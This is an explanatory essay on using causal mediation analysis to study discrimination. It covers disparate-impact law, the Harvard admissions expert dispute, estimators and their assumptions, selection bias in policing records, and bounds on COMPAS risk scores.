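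Tang and colleagues develop the point with a model of college admissions. Applicants live in a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are more likely than others to live in the poor one. Preparation for college depends on the region but, within a region, not on race. If a college reserves places for minority applicants, fewer places are open to everyone else, including non-minority applicants from the poor region. Tang and colleagues prove that this burden becomes more likely as conditions in the two regions become more equal. A plausible reason is that under severe inequality, poor applicants have little chance of an open place, so reserving places takes little from them.

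They also object to the diagrams themselves. A standard causal model describes one person at a time and assumes that changing one person's circumstances doesn't affect others. But raising a family's income also raises the average income of its neighbourhood, which may affect the neighbours' children, whose success then changes the neighbourhood again. Arrows from a person's race to that person's outcome can't represent these effects between people.

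They acknowledge that their admissions model leaves out discrimination within a region. In the running example, equally wealthy children from the two groups still differ by 1.8 points, and a study of wealth alone would miss this. Measuring social determinants therefore seems valuable alongside path analysis, but not in place of it.

### What "everything else the same" covers

US law separates *disparate treatment*, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to direct effects and disparate impact mainly to indirect ones. *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the 1996 ruling that Pearl connected to the natural direct effect, concerns disparate treatment.

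Pearl slightly misquoted the court's test. The full text of *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* on FindLaw reads "everything else had remained the same". Cathy Carson, who is white, claimed that the company had dismissed her because of her race. Her supervisor and her replacement were also white. The judges held that this did not rule out discrimination, since the law protects individuals, not groups. But she lost because she had not produced enough evidence that race was the real reason for her dismissal.

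The judges gave an example of discrimination in which an employer ranks its staff by supervisors' evaluations, then keeps black workers in the top quarter and white workers in the top half. A black worker at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker of the same rank would keep. Workers below the 50th percentile would lose their jobs whatever their race, and those in the top quarter would keep theirs. An average direct effect would combine all these workers, so it is at best indirect evidence about any one of them.

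The test is limited because it takes the supervisors' evaluations as given. If supervisors rate black workers too low, the "everything else" that the court holds the same already contains discrimination, and an employer who used one cut-off for everybody would still pass the test. The same problem arises for any mediator that the decision-maker's own staff produce.

### Disparate impact and its justifications

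The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In Traag and Waltman's terms, the company had a "diploma bias" that produced a racial disparity in hiring.

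Claims about employment now proceed in three steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act:

1. The complaining party shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with *business necessity*.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

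Suppose an employer hires by the exam score in the running example. Applicants from group 1 could point to the gap the score produces, and the employer would have to show that the score is relevant to the job. If the employer did so, the applicants might propose an exam in which private tutoring helps less. Business necessity therefore works much like the label "resolving", except that applicants can still defeat a justified practice at the third step.

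The standard an employer must meet to justify a practice that produces a disparity is now in dispute. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel read disparate-impact liability narrowly in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. It concluded that employers need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. Under this reading, complaining parties must also show that the practice itself, not external factors, caused the disparity.

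The last requirement is difficult to apply to a chain of causes. In *Griggs*, both the diploma rule and unequal schooling were necessary for the extra exclusions of black applicants. If "external factors" includes unequal schooling, even the plaintiffs in *Griggs* might have failed. The requirement is much less strict if it only means that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice that excluded them, as the Supreme Court held in 1989 in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*.

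The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a broader reading pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court later held that this was unlawful discrimination.

By contrast, the National Women's Law Center, which supports disparate impact liability, credits it in *Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact Liability* with making employers examine their selection criteria more rigorously. Burrows (2026), another supporter, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device, including software that scores résumés, must by law measure what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),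 which enforces Title VII, worries that such software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

European Union law sets a higher standard of justification. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Lawyers call this defence *objective justification*, and it is almost never available for direct discrimination. In the *Bilka* case of 1986, a German department store had excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The European Court of Justice held that the store had to show that the exclusion was a suitable and necessary way to meet a real business need.

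European-derived law can also require less explanation of causes. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to explain why older and ethnic-minority civil servants disproportionately failed a promotion test, a pattern nobody had been able to explain. The judges added that the reason might lie outside the employer's control, as when a practice disadvantages women because they do more of the childcare, but the employer still has to justify the practice. Under this approach, a court doesn't need a diagram of the mediators to find a disadvantage, though one might help the employer defend the practice.

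### US federal policy in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate its use as far as possible, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists similar rule changes by the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor the following spring and summer. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission had also given up such cases, according to Law360's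 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC has closed its investigations of charges that rest only on disparate impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a former Amazon delivery driver who challenged this policy by suing the agency after it dismissed her charge. She had complained that strict delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks, which affected women more than men.

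In October 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

However, Congress has not changed Title VII. The National Law Review stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. An employer whose screening software puts one group at a disadvantage therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement, but can still be sued.

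The Supreme Court may soon change the role of such evidence in claims of *intentional* discrimination. On 19 October 2026, it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). After the district began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' schools, the share of Asian American students, who were concentrated in affluent schools, fell. Under a later version of the policy, pupils at affluent schools need higher test results to enter an admissions lottery. A group of parents says the policy is neutral on its face but aims to disadvantage Asian American children.

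Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group that says a neutral policy targets it must show disproportionate harm. In mediation terms, the parents object to the path from race to admission through the school attended. Overall admission rates combine this path with every other advantage or disadvantage, so a group's rate can look favourable even if a new policy has lowered its chances. But a harmful path through school poverty wouldn't by itself show that the district chose the policy because of race.

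### The experts in the Harvard case

The dispute over Harvard's admissions centered on one mediator, the *personal rating* that admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) sued the university in 2014, claiming among other things that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. On average, these applicants had stronger academic ratings than white applicants but weaker personal ratings. The economists who testified for the two sides disagreed about whether to control for the personal rating.

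Peter Arcidiacono, the expert for SFFA, left Harvard's personal rating out of his preferred model because he thought that race influenced it, so controlling for it would hide discrimination that passed through admissions officers' judgements. David Card, the expert for Harvard, included the rating. He argued that it reflects information from essays, recommendations and interviews that no other variable captures, so leaving it out would make differences in that information look like an effect of race.

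Their estimates differed widely. Arcidiacono estimated that if an Asian American man who was not economically disadvantaged had a 25 percent chance of admission, a white man with the same record would have a 35 percent chance. In a later article based on the case, *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, he and his co-authors estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian American applicants at a 19 percent higher rate without the penalty. Card estimated an average effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

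The personal rating explains only part of this disagreement. When Arcidiacono and his co-authors controlled for it, the penalty shrank by less than half. The experts also disagreed about whether to include recruited athletes and the children of alumni, whether to control for parents' occupations, and whether to analyse each year separately. Arcidiacono left both groups out because Harvard gave them large preferences, while Card argued that they competed for the same places as everyone else.

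Both experts could be partly right about the personal rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Asian American applicants are rated 0.3 lower than otherwise similar white applicants, with 0.1 of the gap due to officers' bias and 0.2 due to real differences in the essays and recommendations. If each unit of the rating adds 10 percentage points to the chance of admission and race has no other effect, bias lowers that chance by 1 point. A model that leaves out the rating estimates a penalty of 3 points, and a model that includes it estimates zero. Both are wrong because the rating combines a path that most people would call unfair with information that Harvard was entitled to use.

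The trial judge considered models with and without the rating, and in 2019 she found no intentional discrimination against Asian American applicants. An appeals court agreed. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard because of its open use of race in admissions, without deciding which expert's model was better. Separating the 0.1 from the 0.2 would have required evidence about how officers turned an applicant's file into a rating, such as an experiment in which they rated the same files without knowing the applicants' race.

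## Estimating the effects, and how estimates go wrong

The two experts in the Harvard case analysed the same admissions records but reached very different estimates. Part of their dispute was about fairness, but mediation analysis can also go wrong when everyone agrees on what is fair. In the wealth-and-school example, a regression on group, wealth and school recovers the direct effect of −1 exactly because the equations are linear, the analyst measures both mediators perfectly and no hidden variable biases the estimate. Real data seldom meet these conditions, and we can use the example to calculate how much the estimate changes when one of them fails.

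### The assumptions

The natural direct effect depends on the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)), which nobody can observe. *Identification* means showing that we can compute such an effect from observable data under stated assumptions. Nabi and Shpitser set out the usual assumptions, which need to hold among people with the same baseline characteristics C, such as age. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of".

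| Assumption | In symbols | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause of attribute and outcome | Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C | A shared history produces both group membership and low scores |
| No hidden common cause of attribute and mediator | M(a) ⊥ A, given C | The same history produces both group membership and poor schooling |
| No hidden common cause of mediator and outcome | Y(a, m) ⊥ M, given A and C | Ambitious parents find better schools and also help with homework |
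| Cross-world independence | Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′), given C | A hidden trait affects schooling in one group and exam marks in the other |

The analyst also needs *overlap*, which means that each group includes people at every relevant value of the mediator. If no child in group 1 attends a top school, no data can show how the examiner would mark one who did.

A well-designed experiment could guarantee every assumption in the table except cross-world independence. Y(1, m) describes how an applicant would fare as a member of group 1, and M(0) describes the school she would attend as a member of group 0. No experiment can put the same person in both situations, so none can check whether Y(1, m) and M(0) are related.

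The university admissions example, where the natural direct effect was −0.12, shows how much this matters. In that example, 60 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1 attend selective schools. Among applicants from these schools, the committee admits 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1. It admits 20 percent of applicants from other schools, whichever group they belong to.

Now suppose that 60 percent of families in each group have useful contacts. In group 0, the children of these families are exactly the ones who get into selective schools, and the committee ignores contacts. In group 1, contacts make no difference to schooling, but the committee admits half of the selective-school applicants who have contacts and none of those who don't. All the admission rates stay as they were. But if the committee treated group 0 applicants as members of group 1, it would admit half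 of those from selective schools, because they all have contacts. The group's overall admission rate would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, the same as now. The natural direct effect is therefore zero, not −0.12. Even an experiment that assigned both group and school at random would give the same admission rates whether or not contacts mattered in this way.

The story is contrived, and an analyst who knew about the contacts would try to measure them. In Pearl's models, cross-world independence follows if the error terms of the different equations are independent. Anyone who relies on it is in effect claiming that no unmeasured trait, such as having contacts, enters the equations for both schooling and admission.

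### The mediation formula

With these assumptions, we can replace the unobservable average of Y(1, M(0)) by quantities in the data. Among people with baseline characteristics c, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Split people by the school they would attend in group 0. The average is Σ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, c] × P(M(0) = m | c), where the sum runs over the values of m.
2. By cross-world independence, knowing M(0) tells us nothing about Y(1, m), so the first factor becomes E[Y(1, m) | c].
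3. Without hidden common causes, that factor equals the average outcome we observe in group 1 at mediator value m, which is E[Y | A = 1, m, c]. The second factor likewise equals P(m | A = 0, c), the share of group 0 at that value.

Doing the same for Y(0, M(0)), subtracting, and averaging over the baseline characteristics gives the *mediation formula*:

NDE = Σ {E[Y | A = 1, m, c] − E[Y | A = 0, m, c]} × P(m | A = 0, c) × P(c)

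The sum now runs over the values of both m and c. The earlier calculation of −0.12 used this formula without any baseline characteristics.

### Three estimators

With a *plug-in* estimator, the analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome and another that predicts the mediator, then puts their predictions into the formula. In the admissions example, this gives the earlier figure of 0.26 for the average of Y(1, M(0)). If either model is wrong, the estimate will usually be wrong too.

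A *weighting* estimator doesn't need an outcome model. It weights the actual applicants from group 1 so that their mix of schools matches that of group 0. Each applicant from a selective school counts 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 times, and each from an ordinary school counts 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57 times. Their weighted admission rate is again 0.26. The estimator needs correct models of the mediator and of how group membership depends on the baseline characteristics. It also becomes unstable when the groups differ greatly. If only 1 percent of group 1 came from selective schools, each of those few applicants would count 60 times.

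Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, developed a *multiply robust* estimator that combines the two approaches. It starts with the plug-in estimate and adds a weighted average of the outcome model's errors. Suppose the outcome model ignores schools and predicts an admission rate of 0.23 for everyone in group 1, so the plug-in estimate is also 0.23. That is 0.07 too low for selective schools and 0.03 too high for ordinary ones. With the weights above, these errors average 0.6 × 0.07 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.03, and adding this to 0.23 gives the correct 0.26. Another term corrects errors in the mediator model. With enough data, the estimator converges to the right answer if any two of the three models, for outcome, mediator and attribute, are correct.

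Estimators of this family also work well with machine learning. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* uses them because healthcare spending is hard to model: many people spend nothing and a few spend a great deal. Flexible models need a lot of data to become accurate, but in these estimators their errors affect the result mainly through their product, which is very small when both errors are small. Analysts can therefore still calculate valid confidence intervals. These methods protect against badly chosen equations, but they don't correct for a missing variable.

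### When the attribute affects a confounder

In the wealth-and-school example, 3 points of the gap do not pass through school quality, but a regression that controls for school quality alone estimates this part at 2.3 points. The error comes from the coefficient on school quality, which should be 4. Within each group, children at schools that are 1 unit better come from families that are on average half a unit wealthier, and each unit of wealth adds 2 points when school quality is held fixed. Because the regression omits wealth, its coefficient on school quality is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The groups differ by 0.7 units of school quality, so the regression attributes 3.5 points of the gap to school instead of 2.8, which leaves 2.3.

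Controlling for wealth as well removes this distortion, but also removes the 2-point effect that operates through wealth alone, because wealth is both a confounder and a consequence of group membership. Jackson and VanderWeele's formula gives the correct −3, but relies on linear equations.

If the model is not linear, the data may not determine the effect through school, even if the analyst measures wealth perfectly. In a variation of the example, half of the families in group 0 are rich, compared with a quarter in group 1. Rich families get their child into a good school 80 percent of the time and poor families 20 percent of the time. A child earns 10 extra points only if she has both a good school and a tutor, whom only rich families can afford. Children in group 0 earn 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 extra points on average, and children in group 1 earn 2.

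To find the effect through wealth and then school, we let the school respond to the wealth the family would have in group 1, but keep the tutor the family could afford in group 0. The answer depends on how many of the families that are rich in group 0 would also be rich in group 1:

- If half of them would, the average is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) × 10 = 2.5, so the effect is −1.5.
- If none of them would, because the families that are rich in group 1 are ones that would be poor in group 0, the average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1, so the effect is −3.

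Each family belongs to only one group, so we can never see which families would be rich whichever group they belonged to. The two cases produce exactly the same data. Researchers call wealth a *recanting witness* here, after a court witness who changes her story, because it has to take one value for the school and another for the tutor.

The effect along all the paths through wealth doesn't have this problem, because school and tutor both depend on the family's wealth in group 1. The average is 2 and the effect is −2 in either case. The problem also disappears in the original linear example, because a unit of wealth has the same effect on every child and only the average difference in wealth matters.

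Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, state that, in general, no amount of data can identify an effect without further assumptions if the effect requires one variable to take the values it would have under two different settings of the attribute. If it doesn't, and there are no hidden common causes, a version of the mediation formula applies. They also show that, with hidden variables, an analyst may be able to identify an effect for a whole population but not for a subgroup. For example, an auditor might be able to estimate a direct effect for all applicants but not for those over 50.

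### Measuring wealth badly

Surveys rarely measure family wealth accurately. The data might instead be last year's income in broad bands, or a teenager's guess. Suppose the analyst sees W plus a random error with variance 1, equal to the variance of wealth within each group, and controls for this figure and school quality.

The coefficient on wealth falls from 2 to 0.86 because half of the variation in the recorded figure is noise. The coefficient on school quality rises from 4 to 4.57 because good schooling now partly stands in for wealth. Together, the two mediators account for 0.86 × 1 + 4.57 × 0.7 = 4.06 points of the gap. The remaining 1.74 points are attributed to the direct effect, whose true size is 1 point. An auditor would therefore overstate the examiner's harshness toward group 1 by 74 percent.

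With an error variance of 0.25, the estimate would be −1.33. As the error grows, the estimate approaches −2.3, the figure from the regression that leaves out wealth. Collecting more data makes the analyst more confident in the estimate but doesn't correct it.

In this example, measurement error makes discrimination look worse than it is, but it could also hide a preference for group 1. If the examiner gave group 1 children 1 extra point, the same measurement error would reduce the estimated advantage to only 0.26 points. A university accused of discrimination can therefore reasonably argue that its accuser measured applicants' qualifications poorly, but it should have to show how poorly. A second survey of the same families could reveal how much the recorded figures vary, which would allow the analyst to correct for the error.

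### Records that leave people out

Analysts often have data only on people selected by an earlier decision, such as applicants, employees or people stopped by police. If group membership affects that decision, the groups in the data may no longer be comparable.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines this problem in studies of police violence. Whether an officer stops someone is a mediator between the person's race and the use of force. Police records contain only one value of this mediator, because they omit people whom officers saw but didn't stop. As an invented example, suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people, and the two groups behave in the same ways. In each group, 200 people look seriously suspicious and 800 slightly suspicious. Officers stop everyone who looks seriously suspicious, plus half of the Black people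 who look slightly suspicious. In the same kind of stop, they are also a fifth more likely to use force on a Black person than on a white person.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious suspicion | 200 | 200 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 72 | 60 |
| Stops for slight suspicion | 400 | 0 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 24 | 0 |
| Force per stop | 16% | 30% |
| Force per person seen | 9.6% | 6% |

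An analyst who had only the stop records would conclude that officers treat white people more harshly. If the records included how suspicious each person looked, the analyst could compare only the serious stops and find 12 excess uses of force against Black people. But another 24 happened in stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The true total is 36 out of 96, and the analyst could not find it by controlling for any variable in the records.

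For New York City between 2003 and 2013, Knox and colleagues found a difference of similar size. If officers showed no bias in choosing whom to stop, 10 percent of recorded uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would count as discriminatory. Correcting for biased stops raised that figure to 39 percent. It also raised the estimated number of people handcuffed because of racial bias from 10,000 to about 56,000.

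The correction requires the share of stops of minority civilians that would not have happened to white civilians, which can't be calculated from the records. Knox and colleagues used an estimate of about a third from earlier research. In their *Corrigendum* (2026), they report that a coding error had set the share to 0.35 for Black civilians instead of the stated 0.32, and that fixing this changes the results only slightly. They also assume that officers never stop a white person they would have let pass if that person had belonged to a minority.

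Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, question another part of the approach, its focus on people whom the police have stopped. They prove that being Black can raise both the chance of a stop and the chance of force after one, yet reduce force on average *among stopped people*. This can happen if the records include some white people whom officers would not have stopped had they been Black, because being Black would have spared them any force that followed the stop.

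They propose comparing the risk of force per encounter, meaning per person whom the police see. The ratio of the two groups' risks equals the ratio per stop multiplied by a correction:

Risk ratio = (force per stop, Black ÷ white) × (stops, Black ÷ white) ÷ (encounters, Black ÷ white)

In the invented example, this is (16 ÷ 30) × 3 ÷ 1 = 1.6, which matches 9.6 percent divided by 6 percent. In the New York data, the ratio per stop was 1.29. The corrected ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on the survey used to estimate the racial mix of encounters.

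The corrected ratios depend heavily on that estimate. No survey measures how often officers see people, so Zhao and colleagues used the racial mix of residents or of people who reported contact with the police. If officers patrol mainly in Black neighbourhoods, they see more Black people than a sample of residents would suggest, and the true ratio per encounter is lower than the corrected one. The data also did not record how people were behaving. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the ratios, but think it very unlikely to explain them entirely. The figures are good evidence that the true ratio is above 1.29, but much weaker evidence that it is above 10.

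### The reply about second decisions

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers can often still use such records if they study a later decision by someone else. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to charge the person. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race, but before the prosecutor does. The arrest is therefore a background fact for the prosecutor's decision, not a mediator, in line with Greiner and Rubin's advice on timing.

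The effect they define is E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1], the average difference in charging, among arrested people, between a prosecutor who perceives the person as Black and one who perceives the person as white. Estimating it requires *subset ignorability*, which means that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race the prosecutor perceives is independent of how the prosecutor would decide in either case. This holds if the analyst has data on everything that influences the prosecutor's decision, even if the arrests themselves were discriminatory.

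In simulations where both officers and prosecutors discriminated, 94 to 96 percent of the 95-percent confidence intervals contained the true effect when the analyst had the officer's report, as they should. When the report was missing, only 1 to 30 percent did, and the estimates understated the prosecutors' discrimination. The method is therefore reliable only if the analyst has all the important documents in the file.

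Gaebler and colleagues analysed felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the Black people arrested and 50 percent of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offence and other details, the estimated effect of being Black on the chance of being charged was −0.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.2. Men were 2.5 points more likely to be charged than similar women. The estimate for race is reasonable evidence that race had little direct effect on these prosecutors' decisions, provided they saw nothing important that the researchers did not. But if police officers exaggerated what Black suspects had done, prosecutors who believed the reports would pass on that bias even if the estimated effect was zero.

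The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Knox and colleagues study police use of force, where the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and what to do next. Gaebler and colleagues concede that such cases are difficult, because it is hard to imagine the officer's perception of race changing partway through an encounter. For a university, the argument about timing would let an analyst study how the committee treated applicants even if discrimination had discouraged some people from applying. But the difficulty at Berkeley would remain, because the two groups' applicants might differ in qualities visible to the committee but not to the analyst.

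### Asking about a change in the mediator

Some of these problems disappear if we imagine giving each group 1 child a school drawn at random from those that group 0 children attend, rather than the school she would have attended in the other group. The effect of this change is called an *interventional effect*. The sociologist Ian Lundberg calls the gap that would remain after such a change a *gap-closing estimand*.

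Park, Kang and Lee (2024), in *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Continuous Outcomes*, use the approach to ask how much of the difference in heart health between Black women and white men would disappear if both groups completed college at the same rate. Childhood poverty and abuse affect both college completion and later health, so they play the same part as family wealth in the exam example. In the notation used here, and leaving out baseline characteristics, the remaining gap is:

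Σ E[Y | A = 1, w, s] × P(w | A = 1) × P(s | A = 0) − E[Y | A = 0]

Group 1 children keep their families' wealth, w, and receive school quality, s, from group 0's distribution. In the running example, this gives 2 × (−1) + 4 × 0 − 1 = −3, so equalising schools closes 2.8 points of the gap. No child's wealth has to take two values at once, so the analyst can estimate the remaining gap without assuming linearity or cross-world independence. Park and colleagues add that hidden common causes of race and the outcome no longer matter, because nobody's race changes in this thought experiment.

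One drawback of the new question is that the analyst must specify which schools to equalise. Park and colleagues note that the traditional method, which compares regression coefficients before and after adding the mediator, equalises the mediator only among people with the same childhood circumstances. In the running example, this would mean giving group 1 children the schools of *equally wealthy* group 0 children, which closes the gap by only 0.8 points instead of 2.8. Park and colleagues consider the broader version fairer, because the narrower one leaves in place the effect of childhood poverty on schooling.

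Another drawback of a random draw is that it breaks the link between wealth and school, which can produce strange results. In the variation with tutors, 35 percent of group 1 children attend good schools, compared with 50 percent of group 0. If a lottery raised group 1's share to 50 percent, its average would fall from 2 extra points to 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.25, because many of the places would go to children without tutors. The calculation is correct as a prediction of what a lottery would do, but it doesn't mean that worse schools help group 1.

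Interventional effects also don't solve unmeasured confounding between mediator and outcome, although *Decomposing Discrimination* says they allow it. Its proof equates the average outcome among people who have a given mediator value with the average if everyone were given that value, which is correct only without such confounding. Park and colleagues explicitly assume there is none. If nobody had measured wealth in the running example, the formula for the remaining gap would give −2.3 again.

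Park and colleagues also compared six ways of estimating these effects on simulated data. Regression methods performed best when the relationships were linear. Weighting methods and imputation methods, which fill in each person's outcome under the imagined change, do not assume linearity. But the methods that model the mediator were sensitive to how strongly group membership predicted the mediator relative to how strongly the mediator predicted the outcome.

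### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose someone in the running example controls only for school and interprets the resulting estimate of −2.3 as the examiner's bias. Among children at equally good schools, those in group 1 come from families that are 0.65 units poorer. The error is this difference multiplied by the effect of one unit of wealth, −0.65 × 2 = −1.3, and removing it gives the true direct effect of −1.

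Without data on wealth, the analyst can try different values for these two numbers. If the difference in wealth is 0.65 units, a unit of wealth would have to add about 3.5 points to explain the whole −2.3. A court could then hear evidence on whether private tutoring is that effective.

*Decomposing Discrimination* summarizes such a calculation with an *E-value*. If group 1 applicants are RR times as likely as others to be refused, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). For a ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.4, which means a hidden factor would have to be associated with both group membership and refusal by a ratio of at least 3.4 each to account for the whole difference. The E-value is easy to report, but it doesn't establish whether such a strong factor exists.

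Bounds require fewer guesses. In the admissions example, suppose we accept every assumption except cross-world independence. If the committee treated everyone as group 1, it would admit 30 percent of applicants if all came from selective schools and 20 percent if all came from ordinary ones. All or none of the 30 percent might be people who would attend selective schools in group 0, and all or none of the 20 percent might be people who would attend ordinary schools in group 0. The average of Y(1, M(0)) could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the natural direct effect anywhere from −0.38 to +0.12. An analyst who reports −0.12 relies on an untestable assumption to choose one point in this range. But the range includes both severe discrimination and mild favouritism, so it wouldn't help a court much.

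When the data can't identify an effect, Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the hidden confounder or a good substitute for it, calculating bounds, or estimating a broader effect that includes the path in question. They reject the practice of deleting arrows from the diagram until a formula applies, which they call "redefining success". In the running example, the broader effect is the 4.8 points that run through wealth or school, so the effect through school is at most 4.8 points. This limit holds only because every path lowers group 1's scores. If one path raised them, the combined figure could hide harm along another.

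### Bounds on the COMPAS scores

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate intervals for direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden confounders may be present. Their method has three steps:

1. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference searches the data for patterns of independence and lists the causal diagrams that could have produced them. The researchers then discard diagrams that contradict what they know, such as any in which a criminal record affects a person's age.
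2. For the remaining diagrams, they represent each hidden factor as a variable with a limited number of values. They prove that this loses nothing. With four observed yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values are enough.
3. A computer draws thousands of complete causal models that fit the data and calculates the effect in each. The reported interval contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

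They applied the method to the COMPAS scores from Broward County, counting any score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table gives their results in percentage points.

| Comparison | Gap in high scores | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants with all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 with under 30 | −20.2 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
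| Men with women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The direct effects are estimated for the reverse change, as in the causal explanation formula. If the software treated defendants over 30 as though they were younger, their chance of a high score would rise by between 3 and 45 points. The software seems to penalise youth directly, but the size of the penalty is very uncertain. For sex, the intervals for the indirect and spurious effects both include zero.

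The estimated effects of race are zero because the diagram that Rho and colleagues chose has no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through prior offences. Both effects are therefore zero in every model the computer draws. The whole gap of 25.4 points then has to be spurious, and the narrow interval around it mostly reflects ordinary statistical uncertainty about the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim had treated prior offences as a mediator of race in the same data, which allows for the possibility that biased policing gives Black defendants longer records. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a different search algorithm could produce a different diagram. They also argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair here, because software could infer race from information such as a defendant's zip code.

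The intervals also depend on how the computer samples its models. Where the data can't distinguish between two models, the starting assumptions determine how often each one appears, and more data would not change that. Rho and colleagues note that an analyst who wants the worst case can report the smallest and largest results instead of the middle 95 percent. Their method can also pool results from several diagrams, although they used only one for each comparison in the COMPAS study. Adding a diagram with an arrow from race to prior offences would show how much the result for race depends on leaving that arrow out.

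## What mediation audits have found

Rho and colleagues estimated that race had no effect on COMPAS scores because their diagram had no arrows through which race could affect them. Anyone judging an audit should therefore study the diagram before the estimates. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, a study of peer review at the US National Institutes of Health, explains that omitting an arrow rules out, by assumption, an effect that including it would only allow for. It also helps to ask how the researchers measured the mediators and which assumption would change the answer most if it were false.

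### Test scores, childhood and adult life

The economist Roland Fryer found that controlling for scores on a test taken in youth shrank the gap in log wages between Black and white Americans by 72 percent and eliminated the gap in self-reported health. These results suggested that better education could greatly reduce racial inequality. But Fryer had not controlled for childhood poverty, which could affect both test scores and wages, so Jackson and VanderWeele reanalysed his data.

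The men in the main analysis were 14 to 22 years old in 1979, and their outcomes are from 2006 or 2007. The Black men had scored about one standard deviation lower than the white men on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers arithmetic, mathematics and verbal skills. Almost half of the Black men had grown up in poverty, compared with a tenth of the white men. The table shows how much of each gap would disappear if the two groups were equal in childhood socioeconomic status, test scores or years of education.

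| What becomes equal | Wages | Incarceration | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood status | 26% | 45% | 75% |
| Test scores | 66% | 65% | 85% |
| Childhood status and test scores | 74% | 81% | 137% |
| Years of education | 27% | 13% | 16% |

About 22 percent of the Black men and 7 percent of the white men had spent time in jail or another correctional institution, so the odds were roughly 3.5 times as high for Black men. The health gap was only 0.14 standard deviations, so its percentages are very imprecise. A percentage above 100 means the gap would reverse.

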